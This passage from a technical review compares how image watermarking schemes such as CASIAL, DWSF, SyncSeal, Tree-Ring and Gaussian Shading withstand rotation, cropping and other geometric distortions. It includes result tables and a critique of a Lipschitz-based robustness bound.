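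Souček, Fernandez and colleagues respond by running the complete process during training. They still compute the pattern at 256 by 256 pixels, but they enlarge it, add it to an image with sides of 256 to 768 pixels, transform that image and only then shrink it for the extractor. They also vary the image's shape at random, which produces the mixtures of rotation and shear described above. On 100 photographs, this raised average bit accuracy under geometric changes from 0.81 to 0.93. When they combined cropping, darkening and compression, accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.94.

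The loss differs from HiDDeN's in having no pixel error. Only the message error and an adversary remain, because a pixel error treats a change in a clear sky and a change in foliage alike, although people notice the first much sooner. The training proceeds in three stages:

1. The networks learn from the message error alone, with the watermark at full strength (α = 1) and plainly visible, until bit accuracy stops improving.
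2. The adversary joins in, and α falls gradually to 0.2.
3. The networks continue at the final strength, if necessary with images or distortions chosen for a particular use.

When the developers started training with the weak watermark, or with the adversary already active, bit accuracy stayed at 50 percent and they stopped the run after 100 epochs. A network can therefore fail to learn a transformation because of the order in which it was trained, even if its design would have allowed it to succeed.

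*Pixel Seal* also used far more training than HiDDeN. Its model trained for 600,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 154 million examples. HiDDeN's combined model made 400 passes through 10,000 photographs, or 4 million examples.

### Why architecture matters

*A Geometric Distortion Immunized Deep Watermarking Framework with Robustness Generalizability* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2024) argues that more training examples are not enough for the convolutional networks that most schemes rely on. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. The grid is often three by three. If the picture shifts, the output shifts with it, so a convolutional network can handle translation fairly easily. But the filter does not turn or stretch with the picture. A filter that responds strongly to upright stripes responds less to the same stripes after a 30-degree rotation, so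 the network needs additional filters for the rotated stripes.

A convolution also combines only neighboring values. HiDDeN's decoder has eight layers with 3-by-3 grids, so each value it produces before the final averaging depends on a 17-by-17-pixel patch. Averaging over all patches makes the decoder tolerant of cropping and translation, but the decoder cannot compare distant patches to detect that the image has been rotated.

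Ma and colleagues replaced the fixed grid with two more flexible components. A deformable convolution calculates from the image where each filter should take its samples. A Swin Transformer uses attention, which compares the content at one position with the content at others and combines them with weights that depend on the comparison. It does this within small windows to save computation, and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread. They report 100 percent bit accuracy under almost all the geometric distortions they tested. In *RoWSFormer*, Chen and Li (2024) also argue for a Swin Transformer and report more than 97 percent under rotation, scaling and other affine transformations, which are combinations of scaling, rotation, shear and translation.

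### CASIAL

CASIAL, from July 2026, combines attention with a new way of spreading the message. Qiu and colleagues observe that some earlier embedders, including MBRS, convert the message into a pattern in which each bit affects only part of the image, so a crop can remove a bit entirely. HiDDeN and Video Seal avoid this by copying the message everywhere, but Qiu and colleagues think the repetition changes the image more visibly than necessary.

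CASIAL's embedder computes two sets of features from the image, one for 0 and one for 1, each covering the whole image. For every bit of the message, it places the matching set in that bit's slot. An attention layer then merges all the slots into a single pattern. Every bit therefore influences the entire image, in a way that depends on the image's content. To check this, Qiu and colleagues flipped one bit and compared the two watermarked images. The difference extended across the image and varied from one image to another.

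The extractor uses attention to combine the scattered evidence and give damaged areas less weight. Qiu and colleagues shuffled an image with the jigsaw distortion and recorded which areas the extractor weighted most. When they put the tiles of this attention map back in order, it closely matched the map for the undisturbed image, so the extractor's attention had moved with the content.

For the comparison, they retrained eleven baselines, all versions of eight schemes, with the same distortions, a 64-bit message and images of 128 by 128 pixels. They erased 80 percent of the image, or cropped it to 20 percent and resized what was left. Shear ranged up to 60 degrees, and rotation up to 45 degrees in either direction. The table gives bit accuracy in percent for CASIAL, the three strongest baselines, and two versions of CASIAL that each lack one component.

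| Scheme | Erasing | Crop and resize | Shear | Rotation | Elastic | Jigsaw | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIAL | 98.4 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 40.8 |
| ChunkySeal | 97.5 | 82.3 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 99.9 | 58.3 | 36.9 |
| Video Seal | 98.4 | 51.5 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 58.8 | 36.1 |
| CIN | 99.2 | 54.3 | 94.1 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 53.5 | 36.4 |
| CASIAL without message spreading | 83.0 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 38.9 |
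| CASIAL without attention | 80.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 91.9 | 40.0 |

The other eight baselines averaged between 52 and 67 percent across the six transformations. CASIAL also led on visual quality, so its lead did not come from a stronger watermark. Its PSNR of 40.82 decibels was 3.7 above the best baseline's, and it also led on SSIM and on LPIPS, which measures visual difference using a neural network's features. Part of the visual quality comes from a mask that moves the watermark out of smooth areas. The mask hardly affected PSNR, but it reduced LPIPS from 0.020 to 0.007 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

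These results only partly support the argument about convolutions. Qiu and colleagues count Video Seal among the convolutional designs, yet it read 97 percent of the bits after rotation and 98 percent after shear. *Pixel Seal*'s extractor is also convolutional. CASIAL's large advantage is in the jigsaw test and in cropping followed by resizing, which magnifies the surviving pattern about 2.2 times if the 20 percent refers to area. Networks with fixed filters seem able to learn to handle moderate rotation and shear, but they have more trouble with large changes of scale and rearranged pieces.

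The two reduced versions are harder to interpret than Qiu and colleagues suggest. They conclude that spreading and attention are complementary, since removing either one reduces accuracy under rotation to chance. But both reduced versions also fail on JPEG compression, with about 51 percent accuracy, and on elastic deformation, where even MBRS reaches 89 percent. This looks more like a general failure to train, as in *Pixel Seal*'s failed runs, than the loss of one ability. The version without attention also reads 92 percent of the bits after the jigsaw, the test where gathering displaced evidence should matter most.

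The test set was probably small, too. The accuracies for individual distortions such as JPEG, cropping and jigsaw are all multiples of 1/1,152, as they would be with 18 images of 64 bits each. A test set of that size is large enough to distinguish 98 percent accuracy from 52 percent, but not to rank schemes that differ by a percentage point.

### Beyond the training range

The training loss is an average over the transformations sampled during training, so it does not directly control how the extractor handles others. A scheme that depends on training should therefore read watermarks well inside its training range, keep some accuracy just outside it, and get worse as the transformation moves further away.

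There is evidence that robustness to one distortion carries over to closely related ones. Mareen and colleagues left shear out of their combined model because training on rotation already made it robust enough to shear. This may be because a slight shear is nearly the same as a rotation by half the angle combined with a stretch along one diagonal and a squeeze along the other. In *Robust Spatial-Spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking*, Plata and Syga (2020) sorted distortions into five groups by how they affect the image. They found that training on some members of a group could improve robustness to members left out of training, and they recommend choosing training distortions from several groups.

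A designer can also widen the range, but this makes the watermark weaker or more visible, as happened with the combined model and TrustMark. Combinations are also hard to cover. A homography has eight numbers, and trying ten values of each would take 100 million transformations, nearly as many as the examples in *Pixel Seal*'s entire training. Even a very long run includes only a small fraction of these combinations, so good results on them depend on how well the network generalizes.

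CASIAL averaged 99.6 percent under five unseen distortions, but these were artistic filters, such as crayon and sketch effects, that change an image's appearance and not its geometry. FIN, a baseline that did no better than chance on rotated images, scored 98 percent on the same filters. These tests therefore do not show how well CASIAL survives unseen geometric transformations.

Qiu and colleagues say their network learns a "geometry-invariant" representation. If that is literally true, a network trained on rotations of up to 45 degrees should also read the watermark in an image rotated by 90 degrees, which requires no interpolation and loses no information. If the network has instead learned to handle a particular range of angles, its accuracy should drop somewhere beyond 45 degrees. *SynTag* questions whether a representation invariant to all geometric distortions exists, and its generation-time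 scheme embeds a separate synchronization signal instead.

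## The view that the image must be realigned before reading

Rotating an image mostly just moves its watermark, so a program that can estimate the angle can rotate the image back and read the watermark in its original position. The watermark itself then doesn't have to be robust to rotation. Estimating and undoing a transformation before reading the watermark is called synchronization.

Synchronization separates handling geometric changes from reading the watermark, two tasks that HiDDeN and its successors give to a single extractor. Designers can choose the main watermark for its payload, invisibility and resistance to compression, and leave geometry to a separate component. They can also add that component to a finished scheme without retraining the scheme.

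Realignment is easiest when the owner has the original image. A program can then match distinctive points in the two copies and calculate the homography between them. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, SIFT, a standard method of this kind, located the corners of altered images to within two pixels on average. A public detector seldom has the original, so it usually has to infer the transformation from the altered copy alone.

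### Templates and searches

One solution is to hide a second pattern, a template, whose only purpose is to reveal how the image has moved. Shelby Pereira and Thierry Pun described a well-known version in *Robust template matching for affine resistant image watermarks* (2000). They placed the template in the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. A strong wave appears there as a peak, whose position gives the wave's direction and spacing. Rotating the image rotates the peaks by the same angle, and doubling its size moves them halfway to the center. The extractor knows where the peaks started, so two of them, if not in line with the center, are enough to calculate the rotation, scaling and shear. A shift leaves the peaks in place, so the template cannot measure it, and a perspective change smears them. (Whether a template that anyone can look for also helps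 an attacker is a separate question.)

A detector can instead try many alignments and keep the best. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) describes this search for a watermark written into a grid of square blocks. Cropping hides where the grid began, so the detector tries every possible starting position for the first block. With blocks 16 pixels wide, this takes up to 256 attempts. The detector either reports the highest score or stops at the first one above a threshold. Detection remained strong with up to half the image cropped away.

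*PP-Mark* (2026) searches for a watermark in the latent, the compressed grid of numbers that Stable Diffusion decodes into an image. When an image has been cropped to 75 percent of its area and enlarged to its original size, the method tries shifts by whole grid positions, then refines the best one by fractions of a position. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it detected the watermark in 87 percent of images from one version of Stable Diffusion and 74 percent from a larger one. A separate search over rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction recovered the watermark in 85 and 97 percent of images, respectively, after a rotation of 75 degrees, the only angle reported.

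Searching for the right alignment becomes impractical as the number of unknown parameters grows. A rotation has one, while a perspective change can involve all eight parameters of a homography. Each additional alignment tried also raises the risk of a false alarm.

### Finding the blocks first

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion*, avoid most of the search by making the watermarked areas themselves serve as the template. Their scheme, DWSF, picks random, non-overlapping blocks of 128 by 128 pixels and writes the same 30-bit message into each. The blocks cover at most a quarter of the image, and there are never more than 20. Reading takes four steps:

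1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that seem to belong to watermarked blocks. Embedding disturbs the usual relationship between neighboring pixels, which the network can detect although people cannot.
2. The program draws the smallest rectangle around each marked region. Every block began as an upright square of known size, so the rectangles' tilt and dimensions give the rotation and scale. The program discards outlying estimates and averages the others.
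3. It reverses the transformation, cuts out the blocks and decodes each one.
4. It looks for messages that agree to within five bits, averages them bit by bit and ignores the rest.

After random rotations of up to 30 degrees, DWSF read 98.2 percent of the bits correctly on photographs from ImageNet and 99.6 percent on OpenImages, whose photographs are much larger. SSLW, which hides its message in the features of a pretrained network and does no realignment, did slightly better, with 98.5 and 99.7 percent. DWSF's advantage was in resizing, where it read 99.8 percent of the bits correctly on ImageNet, while SSLW read 84.9 percent.

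Small images leave little room for repeated blocks. An average ImageNet photograph measures 469 by 387 pixels, so a quarter of its area holds only two blocks. This may be why DWSF's accuracy after combined cropping, resizing and compression was 87 percent on ImageNet but about 93 percent on the other two collections. Guo and colleagues held the embedded regions of every scheme to a PSNR of 35 decibels. DWSF's watermarked images as a whole had 42 to 47 decibels, while most rivals had about 35, because DWSF left most of each picture unchanged.

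DWSF's square blocks limit which transformations it can undo. A square looks the same after a flip or a quarter turn, so its outline cannot distinguish a rotation of 50 degrees from one of −40. Fernandez and colleagues therefore list DWSF as handling crops and some rotations, but not flips or perspective changes.

### Patches, and what Google describes

An extractor can also read an image in tiles. *An Efficient and Adaptive Watermark Detection System with Tile-based Error Correction* (2025) combines tiles with Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundant data so that intact tiles can make up for damaged ones. This helps when parts of the image are removed, but shifted content remains a problem unless the tiles line up with the embedder's grid or the extractor tolerates some misalignment.

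Google DeepMind says SynthID can check whether an image, "or part of an image", came from Google's tools. Reading the watermark in patches would explain this, but Gowal and colleagues describe neither patches nor a realignment step. They describe an encoder and a decoder trained on a wide range of transformations, which puts SynthID closer to HiDDeN than to DWSF. The decoder gives one score for the watermark's presence and a separate score for each message bit. Google sets the detection threshold from held-out images instead of assuming that bits decoded from unmarked images behave like fair coin flips, and the system can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

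Gowal and colleagues tested a version called SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 transformations, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Under the geometric transformations, it detected 99.98 percent of watermarked images at random strengths and 99.97 percent at the most severe settings. The next best scheme, WAM (Watermark Anything), detected 84 and 76 percent, and the newer of two Video Seal models detected about 68 and 52 percent. SynthID-O did worse under severe combinations of transformations, detecting 98 percent of the images but reading only 89 percent of the bits correctly.

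The developer ran these tests itself and used the competing methods as released, without retraining them on the 30 transformations. The most severe setting is also not necessarily the hardest, since Gowal and colleagues warn that small rotations may be harder for a network than quarter turns. Still, near-perfect detection without any described realignment step is strong evidence that realignment isn't always necessary.

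### Images generated token by token

The case for realignment is stronger when the watermark depends on exact positions. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) introduced WMAR, a scheme for generators that build an image from tokens, much as a language model builds text. Each token is the number of a codebook entry and corresponds roughly to one patch of the image. During generation, a secret key splits the codebook into "green" and "red" entries, and the generator favors the green ones. To detect the watermark, the owner converts the image back into tokens and counts the green ones.

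On one generator, converting an unaltered image back into tokens recovered only 66 percent of the original tokens, and this fell to 2 percent after a 10-degree rotation and 1 percent after a flip. Jovanović and colleagues retrained the networks that convert between tokens and pixels, which raised detection after compression, noise and similar changes from 26 to 92 percent, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Detection after geometric changes stayed at 1 percent, no better than the false-positive rate. Their training included only slight geometric changes, such as rotations of one degree, but they argue that larger ones inevitably alter the tokens because mirroring a patch, for example, produces a different patch.

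They therefore added a synchronization layer. It uses WAM, which can hide different messages in different parts of an image, to write a different 32-bit message into each quarter. One message is all zeros, one is all ones, one is zeros followed by ones, and one is ones followed by zeros. To realign an altered copy, a program tries a range of rotation angles and, at each, searches for the two perpendicular lines that best separate the four messages. The angle of the lines gives the rotation, the order of the messages indicates whether the image was flipped, and the crossing point gives the amount cropped, provided the crop kept one of the original corners. In one example, a flip raised the watermark's p-value from 5 × 10⁻³⁸ to 0.66, and undoing the flip restored the original value.

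Across three generators, the layer raised average detection under geometric changes from 1–3 percent to 82, 64 and 82 percent. It also lowered detection after other changes by 9 to 13 percentage points. Moderate blur or compression can garble the four messages so that the program corrects for a rotation or crop that never happened, which scrambles the tokens. Severe distortion causes less of this harm because it often erases the messages completely, and the program then leaves the image alone.

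WAM alone detected 95 to 98 percent of the geometrically altered images, more than the combined system that uses it to realign images before reading the token watermark. Jovanović and colleagues still prefer the token watermark because it gives a p-value based on a secret key and better withstands purification, in which a diffusion model adds noise to an image and then removes it. For one generator, the combined system detected 69 percent of purified images, while WAM detected only 6 percent. But purifying and rotating an image could defeat the combined system, since purification can disable the signal needed to undo the rotation.

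### SyncSeal, step by step

Fernandez and colleagues developed SyncSeal to replace WMAR's search with a direct estimate and to cover more transformations. It works with a finished watermark of any kind:

1. After the main watermark is in place, SyncSeal's embedder adds a second faint pattern. Like TrustMark, it computes the pattern at a fixed size, and it weakens the pattern where people would notice it. The pattern carries no message.
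2. SyncSeal's extractor estimates where the altered image's four corners lay in the original, and the program calculates the homography from them.
3. The program applies the inverse, which puts the remaining picture back in its old position.
4. The main extractor reads the result.

Suppose someone keeps only the bottom-right quarter of an image and enlarges it to the full frame. In coordinates that run from −1 to 1, with y increasing downward, the corners of the new image came from (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). For each original point (x, y) and its present position (x′, y′), multiplying out the homography formula gives two linear equations:

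ax + by + c − gxx′ − hyx′ = x′

dx + ey + f − gxy′ − hyy′ = y′

Solving for all four corners gives a = e = 2 and c = f = −1, with the other coefficients zero, so x′ = 2x − 1 and y′ = 2y − 1. The inverse shrinks the picture to half its width and height and returns it to the bottom-right quarter of the frame, leaving the three quarters that were cropped out empty. SyncSeal has thus turned a real crop into the "fake crop" on which MBRS and CIN were trained.

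The embedder and extractor are trained together. Each training image undergoes three random geometric changes and two non-geometric ones, such as compression and blur. The geometric changes include flips, rotations of up to 135 degrees in either direction, crops that keep at least 30 percent of the area, and perspective changes. The loss is the sum of the distances between the predicted and true corners, plus a small adversarial term. This kind of synchronization still depends on training, but the network only has to learn where the image has moved, while the main extractor reads the message.

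### What SyncSeal gains and what it costs

On images 512 pixels wide, the estimated corners were off by an average of 1.3 pixels after a 5-degree rotation, 3.9 after a quarter turn and 8.3 after a strong perspective change. SyncSeal took about 12 milliseconds to estimate a transformation, compared with 565 for WMAR's search, and was much more accurate on crops and perspective changes. WMAR was more accurate on flips, with an error of 1.7 pixels compared with 3.3 for SyncSeal.

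The next table gives Fernandez and colleagues' results before and after adding SyncSeal. The first four rows are bit accuracies, and the last two are detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. For WMAR, the first figure in each pair is the result with WMAR's own synchronization layer.

| Scheme | Unaltered | Flip | Rotation, 30° | Crop, 0.5 | Perspective, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
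| TrustMark | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.53 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| WAM | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.98 |
| CIN | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.51 → 0.98 | 0.49 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.84 |
| MBRS | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Tree-Ring | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.72 | 0.02 → 0.77 |
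| WMAR | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.92 | 0.01 → 0.95 |

The rotation results strongly suggest that rotation displaced these watermarks rather than destroying them. After realignment, TrustMark's bit accuracy rose from chance to 99 percent and Tree-Ring's detection rate rose from zero to 94 percent, although neither watermark had changed.

Accurate realignment is not enough for every scheme. After a flip, SyncSeal's estimate is usually within a few pixels, yet MBRS still decodes a quarter of its bits incorrectly, compared with only 2 percent for CIN. In practice, synchronization reduces a large displacement to a small one, and the main extractor has to tolerate the remaining error. To prepare for this, Guo and colleagues trained their extractor on slight geometric distortions. Jovanović and colleagues found that their one-degree rotations helped to absorb small errors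 in the estimate.

MBRS also lost 3 percentage points on unaltered images because SyncSeal adds a second signal and interpolates the image again. SyncSeal cannot recover an image's original scale. When a perspective change was combined with a 50 percent reduction in contrast, its average corner error rose from 8 pixels to 90, more than a sixth of the image's width. Halving the brightness instead had almost no effect. The training included reduced contrast, so unfamiliarity with that kind of distortion does not explain the failure.

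### When two signals share an image

Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, independently tested SyncSeal with watermarks confined to part of an image, such as a single object. They ran five schemes on 800 images under 55 transformations. Their evidence score is the negative base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so a score of 3 means a p-value of one in a thousand.

SyncSeal raised the average score of MaskWM, a scheme built for such regions, from 5.1 to 10.9 under ten geometric changes. Under rotation alone, the score rose by 8.5. SyncSeal also helped MaskWM find the watermarked region. The score rose from 0.5 to 12.4 after a diagonal flip, which swaps the image's rows and columns, but stayed near zero after a vertical flip.

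SyncSeal's training range may explain the difference between the two flips. A diagonal flip is a horizontal flip plus a quarter turn, and SyncSeal was trained on both. A vertical flip is a horizontal flip plus a half turn, which is outside SyncSeal's 135-degree range for a single rotation. The watermark was still present after the vertical flip, because MaskWM located the flipped region almost perfectly, although it read the bits no better than chance.

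Pixel Seal's score fell when Yao and colleagues added SyncSeal, on both unaltered and geometrically changed images. TrustMark also did slightly worse after some changes, including cropping. Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra signal makes the image unlike the ones Pixel Seal's extractor was trained on.

In the simple multiply-and-add extractor, one signal can disturb another. The extractor scores 4 on the undisturbed pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. Adding a second pattern, −1, 0, +1, 0, changes the received values to 0, +1, 0, −1 and lowers the score to 2, although nothing has moved. Adding +1, −1, +1, −1 instead would leave the score at 4 because its contributions cancel. Interference therefore depends on how much the two patterns overlap and on their relative strength. A neural extractor is harder to analyze because an unfamiliar pattern can also change how it responds to the main one.

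The relative strength of the watermarks may explain why MaskWM benefited and Pixel Seal did not. The watermarked regions covered about 11 percent of the image on average. Based on this and the published PSNR values, MaskWM changed the pixels in its region by roughly 2.5 brightness levels and Pixel Seal by roughly 1.1. SyncSeal changed pixels by roughly 1.7 levels if its pattern was evenly spread, which would make it weaker than MaskWM's watermark but stronger than Pixel Seal's.

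The setup also put Pixel Seal at a disadvantage. It was designed for whole images, but Yao and colleagues kept only the part of its pattern inside the chosen region. Even without SyncSeal or any transformation, it scored 6.7, which corresponds to only about 169 correct bits out of 256 and leaves little margin for interference. Pixel Seal might tolerate SyncSeal better when its watermark covers the whole image.

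Resampling is another possible cause besides interference, because SyncSeal resamples the image whenever it corrects an estimated transformation, even one that never took place. To separate the two effects, researchers could skip the correction when reading unaltered images that carry both signals. If the added pattern is the main cause, designers could train the main extractor on images that contain it. Fernandez et al. and Yao et al. both combined SyncSeal with extractors that had not been trained on its pattern.

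## The view that the mark itself should withstand rotation and scaling

Synchronization needs a second signal, which can disturb the watermark or fail before the watermark does. Writing the watermark into a property of the image that rotation and scaling leave unchanged could avoid this, because the extractor would have no angle to estimate. Most recent schemes of this kind put the watermark in the starting noise of a diffusion model. They work only if the pattern in the noise looks the same after a rotation and if rotating the finished image also rotates the noise that inversion recovers.

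### Turning rotation and scaling into shifts

In an image's Fourier transform, the coefficient F(u, v) belongs to the wave with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. It is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's strength and whose phase gives the position of its crests. Suppose a program shifts the image by a fraction a of its width and b of its height, and pixels that leave at one edge return at the opposite one. The new coefficients are

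F′(u, v) = F(u, v) × e^(−2πi(ua + vb))

The exponential always has magnitude 1, so a shift changes phases but no magnitudes.

The magnitudes otherwise move like the peaks of Pereira and Pun's template: rotating the image by an angle θ turns them by θ, and enlarging it by a factor s moves them from radius ρ to ρ/s. Log-polar coordinates, which record the logarithm of the radius and the angle φ, convert both changes into shifts:

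(ln ρ, φ) → (ln ρ − ln s, φ + θ)

For example, suppose an image contains one wave at radius 20 and 30 degrees and another at radius 8 and 70 degrees. Doubling the image's size and rotating it by 10 degrees moves the first to radius 10 and 40 degrees and the second to radius 4 and 80 degrees. The logarithm of each radius falls by 0.69 and each angle rises by 10 degrees, so the two points keep their relative positions when plotted by log radius and angle. Taking the magnitude of a second Fourier transform removes this shift too. Joseph Ó Ruanaidh and Thierry Pun based a watermark on this procedure, called the Fourier–Mellin method, in the late 1990s.

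The method covers shifts, rotation and uniform scaling. It does not cover stretching an image in one direction, which moves different waves by different amounts, or cropping, which removes content that no change of coordinates can restore. Discarding the phases also leaves less room for a message.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

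x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

Here t is the step number, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises to its last value, T. The network learns to estimate ε from the mixture. DDIM, a common way of generating images, starts from pure noise and repeats three operations:

1. The network estimates the noise in x_t.
2. The program subtracts this noise and divides the rest by √ᾱ_t, which gives a provisional clean image.
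3. It mixes the provisional image with the same estimated noise again, in the proportions for step t − 1.

No step draws new random numbers, so the same noise and prompt always produce the same image. Inversion uses the proportions for step t + 1 in the third operation, and the image becomes noisier until only an estimate of the starting noise is left. The result is approximate because the program uses the network's noise estimate for x_t. It should use the estimate for x_{t+1}, but it has not computed x_{t+1} yet. The prompt is usually unknown too, so the program leaves it empty. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* that the recovered noise is still close enough to the original to carry a watermark.

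Stable Diffusion runs this process on a latent. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent has four channels of 64 by 64 numbers, so each position corresponds to a square of 8 by 8 pixels. A decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels, and an encoder network turns pixels back into a latent for inversion.

### Rings in the noise

Tree-Ring takes the Fourier transform of one channel of the starting noise and overwrites the lowest-frequency coefficients, those within 10 positions of the center. It gives every coefficient in a ring around the center the same random value. It then transforms the result back into noise and generates the image as usual. To detect the watermark, it runs generation in reverse to estimate the starting noise, takes the Fourier transform again and averages the absolute differences between the recovered coefficients and the ring values. It reports a watermark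 if the average is below a threshold.

A rotation of 10 degrees moves a coefficient at radius 8 about 1.4 positions along its ring, where the stored value is the same. If the pattern varied along the ring, the coefficient would land on a different value. Wen and colleagues compared three patterns after a 75-degree rotation by AUC, the probability that a watermarked image scores higher than an unmarked one (0.5 for guessing). The AUC was 0.935 for rings and 0.486 for a random pattern. A disk of zeros reached 0.994, but it reduced image quality more and cannot distinguish one owner from another.

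Tree-Ring, however, uses only part of the Fourier–Mellin method. It compares complex coefficients instead of magnitudes, so shifting the image can impair detection. Moving a 512-pixel image sideways by 50 pixels changes the phase of a wave with five cycles across the width by 176 degrees, which almost reverses its sign. Tree-Ring also doesn't use log-polar coordinates, so enlarging the image by a quarter moves the ring at radius 10 to radius 8, where the detector checks for a different value. The *Supplementary Material of SynTag* gives detection rates of 56 percent after a 50-pixel shift and 20 to 22 percent after an enlargement by a quarter, at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

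### What rings cannot carry

The circle contains about 314 positions but only about ten independent values. Giving every position its own value allows a longer message but removes the protection against rotation.

In the basic form of Gaussian Shading, each encrypted message bit sets the sign of a number in the starting noise. Encryption makes the signs look random, so the noise keeps its normal distribution. A 256-bit message fits 64 times into the 16,384 numbers of the latent, and the extractor takes a majority vote among the copies. But the bits depend on position, and neighboring numbers are unrelated. A rotation of only 5 degrees moves all but the central 2 or 3 percent of the grid by more than half a position. In tests reported in *AnchorMark* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), that rotation reduced Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy to 57 percent and its detection rate to 1.4 percent,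 at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

HSQR, from *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025), writes a pattern like a QR code into a square region of the Fourier transform. Rotating the image also rotates this square, so its cells no longer line up with the detector's grid and its corners fall outside the original region.

*RingID* (Ci, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rings but is designed to make them easier to tell apart, so that a detector can identify which of many keys an image carries. This is harder than detecting that it carries one. The method writes rings into one latent channel and random noise into another, and the detector relies on whichever matches better. In the identification test, as *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* describes it, a program compares the recovered pattern with every key in a pool and picks the closest. Tree-Ring's accuracy in this test was close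 to zero after rotation or after cropping and rescaling.

Tree-Ring can therefore detect a watermark in a rotated image without recognizing its rings. Ci and colleagues trace this to an overlooked step in the program. Noise consists of real numbers, so if one coefficient of its Fourier transform is p + iq, the coefficient on the opposite side of the center must be p − iq. Tree-Ring instead writes p + iq on both sides, so transforming the rings back gives complex numbers. The program discards their imaginary parts, which leaves only p on each ring.

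This makes the coefficients inside the circle smaller than usual. Suppose that ring values and ordinary coefficients both have an average squared magnitude of 1. The average squared distance from the stored rings is then 2 for an unmarked image and 0.5 for a perfectly recovered watermark. If every ring lands in the wrong place, the distance is 1.5, still less than for an unmarked image. A detector can use this difference to recognize a watermark, but not to identify whose it is. A random pattern that respects the symmetry loses nothing in this step, which may be why Wen and colleagues' random pattern fell to chance after rotation.

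### The objection that inversion amplifies small changes

Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, argue that better patterns cannot solve the problem. A symmetric pattern helps only if inverting a rotated image yields noise rotated by the same angle. They argue that it does not, and that inversion also amplifies small differences between images. They recommend post-hoc schemes instead, including Pixel Seal.

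They measure amplification with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of an operation is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs. For inversion, they derive an upper limit of

√(1 − ᾱ_T) / √(1 − ᾱ₀)

If noise makes up 0.1 percent of the variance at the first step and nearly all of it at the last, the limit is about 32.

From such constants, they derive a condition that guarantees detection. Two watermark patterns that differ by at most r produce images that differ by at most L_write × r, where L_write is the Lipschitz constant of the whole path from pattern to pixels. Suppose someone applies a transformation with constant L_T, and suppose that it changes no watermarked image by more than L_write × r. The original image and the transformed version of the second image then differ by at most (1 + L_T) × L_write × r. Reading the watermark multiplies this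 difference by at most L_read, the constant of the path from pixels back to pattern. If the detector accepts patterns up to a distance R from the true one, detection is certain when

L_T ≤ R / (L_read × L_write × r) − 1

The allowance r represents errors that occur even in unaltered images, for example because inversion is approximate. A lower false-positive rate requires a smaller R, so fewer transformations satisfy the condition.

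The proof assumes that the network estimates noise as well as possible and that noisy images follow a log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has a single region of high probability, which is doubtful for images as different as faces and landscapes. If this assumption fails, amplification could exceed the calculated limits. The proof also assumes that reading exactly reverses writing, but r is needed because the reversal is inexact. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the network and inversion may not hold in practice.

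They generated 1,000 pairs of watermarked and unmarked images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used them to set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. They then applied ten kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to 100 watermarked images. Stronger distortions generally pushed the recovered pattern further from the true one. Even a 5-degree rotation moved Tree-Ring's pattern measurably, but they judged HSQR, not Tree-Ring, to be vulnerable to rotation in this test.

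### Whether the limit is intrinsic

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a watermark that fails it may still survive. Yeh and colleagues' own measurements show that the condition can explain little. Tree-Ring's threshold R was 77.1, and the largest distance for an unaltered image was 60.5, a reasonable value for r. If reading reverses writing, L_read × L_write must be at least 1, because the two operations together preserve distances. Leaving an image unaltered also preserves distances, so L_T is 1, and the condition requires R to be at least 2r, or 121. An unaltered image therefore fails the condition, even though the detector easily detects its watermark.

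Lipschitz constants also measure only the size of a change, not its direction. A rotation can move every number in the noise and still leave a ring intact. Rotation has an L_T of about 1, while brightening by a factor of six has an L_T of up to 6. But in Wen and colleagues' tests, rotation did more harm (an AUC of 0.935) than random brightness changes of up to sixfold (0.983).

Yeh and colleagues also offer a proof that rotation, scaling and translation change what inversion recovers, even after a Fourier–Mellin transform. They first show that two different images must come from different starting noise. But an invariant can give the same result for different inputs, as the Fourier–Mellin method does for an image and its rotated copy. They argue that inversion distorts the noise too irregularly for the results to be exactly equal in practice, but a detector with a threshold doesn't require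 exact equality. They also argue that inversion enlarges most differences between images, but they treat the difference between two images as a random direction, while the difference made by a rotation is highly structured.

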